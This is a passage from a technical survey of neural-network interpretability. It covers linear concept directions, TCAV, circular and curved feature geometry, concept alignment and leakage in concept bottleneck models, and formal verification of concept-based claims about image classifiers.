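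Most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles under the estimated inner product, but this is weaker evidence than the held-out pairs and the interventions. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling by the covariance can produce near-right angles without any independent concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar objection, that the pattern appears even where it shouldn't.

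The theory also has a narrow scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no pairs of single words like king/queen, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". But the derivation requires the output to depend on h only through h · u(y), which is true only at the last layer. Experiments tend to find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

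### Testing with concept activation vectors

An older method works at any layer and lets users define a concept with examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) call it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter when an image classifier identifies zebras, users collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, then train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations the two sets produce. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

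Let g(h) be the score that the rest of the network gives to "zebra". The network's sensitivity to stripes on input x is the directional derivative, the rate at which g changes as h moves along v:

S(x) = ∇g(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and there are four zebra pictures:

| Picture | Gradient ∇g(h) | Sensitivity S(x) |
|---|---|---|
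| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Pictures 1 and 2 count equally, although the sensitivity for picture 1 is five times as large.

A classifier trained on a meaningless set of pictures also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. With this method, they confirmed that stripes matter for identifying zebras, and red for identifying fire engines, in two widely used image classifiers.

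The significance test detects unstable vectors, but not a stable vector that points in the wrong direction. In the four-picture network, the score for "not red" is −h₂, so its gradient is (0, −1) everywhere and wheels have no effect on it. But the boundary that separates cars from balls with the widest margin gives v = (0.71, −0.71). The sensitivity is then 0.71 for both blue pictures, so the TCAV score is 1, which wrongly suggests that wheels always push the network towards "not red". Retraining with other random pictures won't help as long as the classifier keeps using the second neuron to cancel redness.

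Subtracting averages works better here. The cars' average activations are (1.5, 0.5) and the balls' are (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0) and the sensitivity along it is 0, which is correct. But this works only because half the cars and half the balls are red. If most of the cars were red and most of the balls blue, the difference would also include redness. Concepts in real photographs overlap like this too. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes.

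### Concepts that need more than one direction

So far, each concept has had a vector, even if the right one was hard to find. But in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle.

Projecting a circle of the seven days onto one direction flattens it. If the direction points at Monday, the projection is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. This identifies Monday but doesn't distinguish between days that share a value. Turning the direction slightly toward Tuesday gives all seven days different values, but puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

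A plane can also hold two unrelated one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues define when a feature really needs several dimensions. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that are either independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

or a mixture, in which the parts aren't active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent, and breeds of dog might form a mixture. A circle is neither. Real data satisfy these conditions only by degrees, so they measured how close each candidate came. Among 1,000 clusters of SAE units from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the clusters for weekdays, years and months all ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility.

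They also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activations for that word. GPT-2 has the circles too, but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having the circles doesn't show that a model can use them for arithmetic.

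A concept's values can also lie along a curve, even when a linear probe predicts them almost perfectly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. A linear probe recovered the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. Similarly, you can predict how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height above the ground, even though their path is curved. Changing the count within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

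Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a separate dimension for every count, which would be wasteful, and a single line, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. They also found ten sparse units that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Together, these units trace the curve closely, so one can describe the representation as either a family of units or a curve.

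Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, looked for multi-dimensional features. Their method resembles an SAE, but switches whole blocks of directions on or off together. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions typically used two to four. They conclude that most concepts in vision models are multi-dimensional. That may be right, but a block that uses several dimensions could also be combining several simple concepts that tend to appear together.

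### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

If the activations for a concept lie along a curve, steering in a straight line can push them outside the region that ordinary inputs produce. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example from a small model that predicts pictures of a car on a hill. Moving the model's activations along a fitted curve made the car roll smoothly over the slope, whereas moving them in a straight line garbled the pictures or made the car jump.

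In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along the curve correlated with differences in the model's outputs at 0.89 for months and 0.999 for ages, compared with 0.53 and 0.36 for straight-line distances. Steering along the weekday curve moved probability from one day to the next in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

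However, a curve fitted through seven points doesn't alone show what happens between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in the same model in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly between days. The smoothness seems to have come from steering so near the output, where small changes in the activations affect the output probabilities almost directly.

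Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step off the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours.

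Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. They mostly moved the activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift that context gave every day alike. The weekdays therefore look more like seven spokes than a continuous ring. But weekdays are discrete, so this result may not apply to colours or character counts.

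### Does "linear" mean one-dimensional?

Defenders of the linear picture can accept most of this evidence. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues that the original hypothesis had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim more important. It means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors, and a stronger feature by scaling up its vector.

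A circle can meet both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from the centre. The angle of the ray gives the day and the distance along it gives the strength, so a multi-dimensional feature is like a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The seven spokes also fit Olah's account, since activations moved inwards along a spoke as the prompts became less certain.

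Olah's version could still be proved false. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network that stores the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion. A vector's length in this network helps determine which position it represents, so scaling the vector up does more than strengthen the same feature. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a milder problem in how language models represent probability distributions, where the best probe direction rotates as the distribution's mean changes. One fixed direction fails in this case, but a two-dimensional subspace may be enough.

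*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles like the one for months can also emerge as by-products when a network compresses one-dimensional features that are correlated in the data. On this view, the circle reflects which months appear in similar contexts, and the network does not have to use it to calculate anything. The paper also found features that store coordinates or trigonometric values along a direction, which may be exceptions to linearity in Olah's sense.

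All of this contradicts the strong claim that every concept has its own direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls that claim "almost certainly false" for current language models, but notes that directions approximate many concepts well over a useful range.

### When is one direction enough?

It is reasonable to look for a single direction when a concept has two values, such as French or Spanish, or varies only in strength. The evidence should include examples in which other properties vary independently of the concept, or the direction will also reflect those properties. Probe weights support the claim that a concept is readable from the activations, but showing what would change the concept requires the difference between activations with and without it.

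A single direction is not enough for a concept with many ordered or cyclic values, even if a probe reads it with an R² near 1. A mapping for weekdays has to specify a plane and each day's position in it. It should also specify whether the points between days mean anything, because the straight line from Monday's activations to Thursday's may cross a region that no input produces. Steering partway along that line can leave the activations in that region, whereas replacing Monday's activations with Thursday's avoids it.

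Allowing any curved map from activations to concepts would cover all these shapes, but a flexible enough map can fit almost anything. A proposed curve therefore needs evidence beyond a good fit, such as inputs whose activations land between the fitted points, and interventions there that change the output as the curve predicts.

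## When can a human's word for a concept be attached to a model's variable?

The probes and concept vectors in the previous section take their names from labelled examples, such as pictures that someone sorted as striped. Another person might have sorted the pictures differently, and the vector learned from them might track more than stripes. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) propose conditions under which a human's word for a concept fits a model's variable.

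In this framework, factors in the world cause an input x. A person and a machine both receive x, and each turns it into a set of variables. The person's variables are named concepts, such as colour and shape. The machine's variables are numbers computed from x, such as a neuron's activation or a probe's output, and they have no names yet.

A person's concepts can differ from the true causes of the input. Biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by redness. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped produce an image. A model could therefore recover every true cause of its data and still have variables that nobody could name.

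### Turning one knob at a time

Suppose the person has a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. Turning the "size" knob makes the object in the picture larger and leaves everything else alone. If one variable on the display moves, the person can call it "size". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer. It works if the variables are aligned with the concepts, which means that each variable hⱼ has the form

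hⱼ = μⱼ(Cᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Cᵢ is a single concept, Nⱼ is independent random noise, and two conditions hold:

- While Cᵢ stays fixed, forcing other factors to new values doesn't change hⱼ, whether or not those factors have names.
- On average over the noise, hⱼ always rises as Cᵢ rises, or always falls.

Every concept needs at least one variable and may have several. For example, temperature could have one variable in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

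The first condition is known as disentanglement. To see why it isn't enough, consider a variable that encodes six sizes in scrambled order:

| Size of the object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine variable | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Only size affects this variable, so it is disentangled. But as the person turns the knob from 2 to 4, the variable jumps from 1 to 6 and then drops to 2. The person can't guess from this what value the variable will take at 5, or whether a higher value means a larger object, so the variable fails the second condition.

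The second condition matters most for quantities with many values, since with only six sizes one could write down the table. The condition also makes little sense for concepts without an order, such as shape. For these, Marconato and colleagues let a group of variables stand for one concept, for example one yes-or-no variable per shape.

### Measuring disentanglement

One measure of disentanglement is PIDA, short for post-interventional disagreement, which Suter and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares how a variable behaves when we fix one concept with how it behaves when we also force the other factors to particular values:

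PIDA = d( p(hⱼ | do(Cᵢ = c)), p(hⱼ | do(Cᵢ = c, C₋ᵢ = c′)) )

Here do(Cᵢ = c) means forcing the concept to the value c, C₋ᵢ stands for all the other factors, and d is a distance between the two distributions. We score a concept and a variable by taking the largest PIDA over all choices of c′ and averaging that maximum over c. The machine's variables are disentangled if each one has a score of zero with some concept.

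In the four-picture network from the first section, neuron h₁ adds "has wheels" to "is red". Let d be the difference between averages. If we force wheels to be present and let the colour vary, h₁ averages 1.5. If we also force the object to be red, h₁ is 2, so the PIDA is 0.5. The PIDA is also 0.5 if we fix the colour and vary the wheels, so h₁ isn't disentangled. The probe for wheels, h₁ − h₂, doesn't vary with the colour, so its PIDA for wheels is zero. It also rises when we add wheels, so it satisfies both conditions.

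Alignment justifies calling the probe's output "wheels", even though the network does not use that output. Causal abstraction addresses the separate question of whether a network uses a concept.

Computing PIDA requires inputs in which one factor changes while the others stay fixed. These are easy to make with computer-generated images but hard with photographs. PIDA also doesn't test the second condition. For that, Marconato and colleagues suggest using a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in the model's variables.

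### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the designer chooses which concept each variable will represent before training the model. The first part of the network computes one variable for each concept, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". The second part uses those variables to predict a label, such as the species of bird. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the label. If the model gets a concept wrong, a user can overwrite that variable with the correct value, and the second part recomputes the label.

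Training a variable to predict a concept doesn't stop it from carrying other information. Suppose a model has to distinguish cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concepts can't separate them. But if the fur variable is 0.93 for cats and 0.97 for dogs, the second part of the model can use that difference to identify the species, which researchers call concept leakage.

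An experiment in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) shows how much information about one concept can leak into the variables for others. The researchers trained a model on dSprites, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple white shapes on a black background. During training, the shape, size and rotation varied, and the model received labels for all three, but the position stayed near the centre. The researchers then moved the shapes around and used the variables for shape, size and rotation to predict a label that depended only on position. The leakage score, 2|accuracy − ½|, was 80%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

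Their own model had negligible leakage, but only because it rejected pictures unlike its training data and gave them random labels. Without this step, its leakage was 98%. Rejection kept the model from using the information about position, but that information was still in the variables.

The 2023 framework turns this kind of test into a definition. Let Y be a label that depends only on factors outside the named concepts, such as position. Leakage is the advantage that the named variables h give in predicting Y:

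Λ = max E[log q(Y | h)] − max E[log r(Y)]

The first term is the score of the best predictor with access to h, and the second is the score of the best predictor without it. The definition requires position to vary independently of the named concepts, because if large shapes usually appeared near the top, even a perfect size variable would help predict position.

Marconato and colleagues prove that

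I(h; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(U; Y)

where U stands for the factors that determine Y, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If Y has two equally common values, Λ can't exceed 1 bit, and predicting Y with 90% accuracy implies a leakage of at least 0.53 bits.

Alignment excludes leakage because an aligned variable depends only on its own concept and on noise. If position varies independently of both, the variable contains no information about position, and Λ is zero. A variable without leakage can still be unaligned, as the scrambled size variable is. Alignment also excludes leakage only for the inputs on which it holds. In the dSprites experiment, training did not push the model's variables to be independent of position away from the centre.

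### Should one remove the leakage?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) measured leakage, the information a model's variables carry beyond their named concepts, on five datasets. In MPI3D, which shows a robot arm holding an object, the task was to identify the object's shape, and the named concepts were other properties, such as its colour and size. These properties reveal little about shape, but a standard concept bottleneck model still identified it with 99.9% accuracy. The model's variables also removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, beyond what the concepts reveal.

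To stop this, Almudévar and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each yes-or-no variable towards 3 when its concept applies and towards −3 when it doesn't. With the strongest penalty, leakage about horizontal position fell to 0.0% and task accuracy to 24.9%. On CUB, a dataset of annotated bird photographs, the penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4% and task accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8%, so high concept accuracy doesn't show that a model is free of leakage.

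*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the task accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best predictor given the true concepts. This measure is easy to interpret, but it misses leaked information that doesn't help with the task. In MPI3D, the standard model's variables also carried information about the arm's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

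Removing leakage lowers a model's accuracy on its task when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that some leakage is benign. With 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the species. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. The two models also used the concepts similarly. Of the five units with the largest weights for a species, they shared 4.3 on average, while two training runs of the low-leakage model shared 4.5.

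These results depended on training the larger model to predict the species well after all its concepts had been corrected. Without this training, the overlap fell to 2.0. The named variables in such a model can still be aligned, because the extra information can stay in unnamed units. But an explanation that mentions only the named concepts then leaves out part of what determined the answer.

Users also rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, using 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of cases the average error was at some point higher than before the first correction. Adding a penalty on corrections that increase the error reduced this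 to 51.4%. These figures count increases of any size, and the increases were small even without the penalty.

Verghese and colleagues also prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. The conditions require the unnamed units to hold the information that the concepts lack, and each concept's information to stay in its own variable. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the variables alone could guarantee helpful corrections, because the result also depends on the part of the model that uses them. Alignment has the same limitation, because it constrains how the variables respond to changes in the world but not how the rest of the model responds when someone overwrites them.

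### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Leakage adds information to a concept's variable. A model can also learn a different concept, especially if it is trained without concept labels. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of handwritten digits and asked whether the sum was odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but a model that learns only whether each digit is odd can answer perfectly.

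Under one definition, a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones after reordering the variables and renaming their values, and its rule for computing the answer undoes these changes. This is weaker than alignment because it allows the values to be in scrambled order. That seems reasonable for digits treated as ten categories, since one can recover their names from a table.

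The training data often allow many unintended solutions. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 if the model already has the correct rule for computing the answer, and about 100,000 if it must also learn the rule. In experiments with all ten digits and no concept labels, six models predicted the answer with F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.99, but the digits with scores of only 0.07 to 0.49. When the task was to give the sum itself, which provably allows no unintended solutions, the scores for the digits were between 0.80 and 0.99.

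The wrong concepts caused errors on new kinds of input. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. Its F1 was 0.01, so it was almost always wrong. This can happen, for example, if the model codes odd as 1 and even as 0, then subtracts the second digit's code from the first's. The result is right for every kind of pair in the training data, but it is −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

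Concept labels for all the training examples raised the score to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the second part of the model on the true digits and their correct answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) similarly concludes that concept labels help, but don't eliminate all of these shortcuts.

### Concepts that affect each other

So far, turning one knob has not changed the others. But heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob changes the machine's variables for both temperature and colour. To tell the variables apart, the person also has to change the colour alone, for example by painting the metal, which should change only the colour variable. Alignment is still possible because temperature affects the colour variable only by changing the metal's colour.

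Marconato and colleagues also extend the definition to groups of concepts, allowing variables to mix concepts within a group but not between groups. For example, a model might represent a position by its distance and angle from the centre, each of which depends on both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The extended definition requires a reversible transformation that a person can follow in their head, instead of a steady rise or fall.

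Mathematics can't determine which groups of variables a person can understand. People may understand position in polar coordinates, but a group that mixes the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably confuse anyone. Marconato and colleagues suggest testing this with user studies. They also say that no existing measure of alignment suits concepts that affect each other.

### Whose concepts?

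Alignment also depends on whose concepts we use. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while a patient may never have heard of it. Labels from crowd workers or language models don't solve this problem, because they may not match how a particular person uses the words.

That person may have to label many examples. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching a model's variables to n independent yes-or-no concepts can take up to 2ⁿ labeled examples (more than a million for 20 concepts) if the variables mix the concepts, but only a number proportional to n if the variables are aligned with the concepts.

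However, alignment doesn't have to be perfect or hold everywhere. People can communicate even when they use words slightly differently. If a model only classifies apples as ripe or unripe, its colour variable has to match the person's idea of red, but it doesn't have to match their idea of blue.

### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a broader definition. A symmetry is a transformation that preserves some structure, and they hypothesise that a model is interpretable to a given person if it satisfies four of them:

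- Translating an input into the person's terms and letting the person predict the answer gives the same result as running the model and translating its answer.
- The model compresses the input without losing information that matters for the task.
- Translation preserves the meaning of concepts.
- The model has a structure that the person can reason about.

The first symmetry is based on the work of Marconato and colleagues. Testing it directly would require checking every input, and even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions. The second symmetry makes the task smaller by replacing the input with a summary. The fourth symmetry depends on the person. Someone who can only add up weighted evidence can't predict a model that answers yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, but someone who can reason about more complicated rules may be able to.

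The third is closest to alignment. Barbiero and colleagues define concepts in the same way as the formal concepts in the section on sets of inputs, but with words in place of units. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, while translating it as "un" is not. Alignment is stricter in one respect, since a variable must also rise or fall steadily with the strength of its concept.

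Barbiero and colleagues write that concept bottleneck models satisfy the third symmetry by construction, because their variables come from the user's own concepts. They present no experiments, and the MPI3D results count against this claim. If a model can identify an object's shape from variables labelled with the object's other properties, those variables don't mean what the user means by the labels.

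## How can statements about concepts be given meaning inside a network, and be proved?

Once concepts have names, people want to combine them into claims, such as "if the model predicts truck, it has found wheels rather than ears". In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) designed Con_spec, a language for such claims, and tried to prove some of them about an image classifier. A proof would cover every input in a region, including untested ones.

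### The language

Con_spec has two basic statements about an input x. The first, predict(c), is true if the model gives its highest score to class c. The second, C₁ > C₂, is true if the concept C₁ is more strongly present in x than C₂. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these into longer statements, which also makes it possible to write "if … then". The claim about trucks becomes

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

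This has no meaning until something measures how strongly a concept is present. A concept representation map, rep, does this by assigning each concept name a function from inputs to numbers. "Wheels > ears" is then true of x when

rep(wheels)(x) > rep(ears)(x)

A model f satisfies a statement e over a set of inputs B, relative to rep, if e is true of every x in B. We write this as (f, rep, B) ⊨ e. Under this definition, any function can serve as the measure of wheels, even one that measures them poorly.

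The language can only be used to compare concepts, not to state directly that a picture has wheels. The nearest substitute, hasCon(wheels), requires wheels to be stronger than every other concept on a list. If the list for wheels included "metallic" and the list for metallic included "wheels", no truck could count as having both, because each concept would have to be stronger than the other. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually list only concepts that are irrelevant to the picture.

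### Measuring concepts with CLIP

Probes need labelled examples of each concept. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text that maps both into the same vector space. For each concept, they write dozens of captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and average the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces to get a concept vector v_C.

The model they wanted to study was ResNet18, a common image classifier. They split it into an encoder, which turns a picture into 512 activations h, and a head, which turns h into a score for each class. To compare h with the concept vectors, they fitted an affine map, Mh + d, that brings ResNet18's activations for each training picture as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same picture. The strength of a concept is then the cosine

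rep(C)(x) = cos(Mh + d, v_C)

When we compare two concepts, the length of Mh + d appears in both cosines and cancels. If we scale the concept vectors to length 1, "wheels > ears" is true exactly when

(v_wheels − v_ears) · (Mh + d) > 0

This is a linear probe on ResNet18's activations whose weights come from captions and the fitted map, not from labelled pictures of wheels and ears.

### Why only the head needs checking

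Checking a statement for every possible picture would normally involve all of ResNet18 and CLIP's image encoder, which is far too much for an exact method. Mangal and colleagues prove that

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e exactly when (head, rep′, encoder(B)) ⊨ e

where rep′ makes the same measurements as rep but starts from h, and encoder(B) is the set of activations that the inputs in B produce. The proof works through the structure of the statement. Both basic statements depend on the picture only through h, so they have the same truth value on either side. "Not", "and" and "or" then preserve the agreement.

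ResNet18's head is a single linear layer, so the remaining problem is small. But the theorem requires the exact set of activations that the pictures in B produce, and nobody knows how to describe that set for all realistic pictures of trucks. The researchers had to replace it with simpler regions.

### Does the map measure the right concepts?

The case study used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and text. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training photographs had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, so 72 comparisons should hold for them, including wheels > ears. There are 522 such comparisons across the ten classes.

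On test pictures, the affine map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. This average doesn't show whether the unexplained variance matters for a particular comparison. A map could fit most directions well but fit poorly along the one that separates wheels from ears.

So the researchers also measured how often each comparison held on test pictures of the relevant class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons involving text, and the results for cars were similar. CLIP's own vectors and the mapped ResNet18 activations gave much the same pattern.

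### Searching for counterexamples

To prove a statement, Mangal and colleagues search for activations that violate it. For the claim about trucks, the search looks for an h that meets four conditions:

- h lies in the chosen region.
- The head gives truck the highest score.
- z = Mh + d.
- v_ears · z > v_wheels · z + ε, with both concept vectors scaled to length 1.

All of these are linear, so a standard solver can find the largest possible ε or show that no violation exists. Each search took at most a few seconds. The searches covered only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training pictures.

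The regions were boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 activations. The first method took the smallest box around the activations of all pictures that the model classified as trucks. The second used only the pictures that the model classified correctly. The third divided the pictures into groups with similar patterns of active neurons and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

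For every statement, the largest violation was smaller in the second box than in the first, and it was generally smaller still in the third set of boxes. Mangal and colleagues expected this because the model should satisfy more of the statements where its answers are right. However, the second box lies inside the first, so its largest violation couldn't have been greater, whatever the model had learned. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations, but each contained only one point. Other boxes satisfied some statements and violated others.

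They also tested CLIP as a classifier, using boxes centred on the average vector for each class. The solver found a counterexample to every statement. The largest violations were around 0.3 when the box extended a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, and about 6 when it extended two standard deviations. The calculation doesn't divide by the length of z, so these numbers partly reflect how long the vectors in the box can be, and they can exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines.

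A counterexample doesn't have to correspond to a real picture. If two pictures of trucks produce the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which perhaps no picture produces. With 512 activations, most of a box may consist of such points. Including them makes statements harder to prove, but a proof for the whole box still covers every picture whose activations lie inside it.

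### A valid proof of a false claim

Even a successful proof is only as good as the concept representation map. The four-picture network from the first section, which predicts "red" or "not red", shows what can go wrong. Suppose a map measures "has wheels" by the first neuron, h₁, and "is a ball" by 1 − h₁. Consider the statement

predict(red) ⇒ wheels > ball

The red car scores 2 for wheels and −1 for ball, and the red ball scores 1 for wheels and 0 for ball. The model doesn't predict red for the blue pictures, so the statement is true of all four. The proof is correct, but the claim it seems to establish is false, because the red ball has no wheels. It scores 1 for wheels because the map counts redness as wheels. If we measure wheels correctly, by h₁ − h₂, the red ball scores 0 for wheels and 1 for ball, and the solver would return it as a counterexample.

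A statistical check wouldn't catch the mistake if the test pictures included only red cars and blue balls.

The check on RIVAL10 has a similar weakness, because it tests what is typical of a class. Suppose we define the strength of each concept as the highest score that ResNet18 gives to any class the concept is relevant to. When the model predicts truck, wheels gets the truck score, while ears gets the score of some other class, which must be lower. The same reasoning proves all 522 comparisons for every possible input, if the model predicts the class in question. This map contains no information about wheels beyond the class scores, yet it would also do well in the statistical check, because every comparison holds whenever the model classifies a picture correctly, which it does for 96.73% of the test pictures.

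The CLIP map isn't built this way, but the check can't show how far it differs. A better test would compare pictures of trucks with visible wheels to pictures of trucks with their wheels out of the frame. RIVAL10's labels for individual pictures would allow this, but Mangal and colleagues used them only to choose the comparisons. They acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the map, and recommend restricting the proofs to concepts that CLIP represents well.

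Even with a correct map, the statement about trucks wouldn't show that the model uses wheels. Mangal and colleagues call such statements formal explanations, which is too generous because they only describe what accompanies a prediction.

### When the two activation spaces disagree

Mangal and colleagues show two pictures that CLIP's classifier labels differently when it receives mapped ResNet18 activations instead of CLIP's own. The first shows a plane, which CLIP classified correctly. ResNet18 classified it as a ship, and so did CLIP's classifier when given the mapped activations. The second shows a ship that ResNet18 classified as a frog, and CLIP's classifier made the same error with the mapped activations.

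They present these pictures as evidence that the two spaces are not faithfully aligned, since faithful alignment would require the mapped activations to equal CLIP's vector for every picture. But if ResNet18's encoder represents the plane as a ship, a good translation should preserve that error. Perfect agreement with CLIP would be the wrong goal because it would hide how ResNet18 represents pictures differently.

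*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses such disagreements to locate errors. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test pictures, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of these 145, the mapped activations gave a different label from CLIP's, and the researchers attributed the error to the encoder. For the other 84, the mapped activations gave the correct label, so the researchers attributed the error to the head.

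This diagnosis assumes that the map is good, since a bad map could also change the label. To test the method, Hu and colleagues damaged parts of the network. When they randomised some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 4,571 to the head and 101 to the encoder. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and wrongly attributed 3,064 to the head. The method also works only where CLIP is reliable, and CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the pictures.

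Hu and colleagues used statistics instead of proof. For each picture, they compared every pair of the 18 concepts, then looked for pictures with an unusual pattern of results. For one kind of adversarial attack, which makes small changes to a picture to fool the model, this method flagged 68% of the altered pictures and correctly passed 79% of the unaltered ones.

### Which concepts does a prediction need?

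Later work has moved closer to the question of use. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erase concepts from the activations and see whether the prediction changes. They look for two kinds of set:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever of the other concepts one erases.
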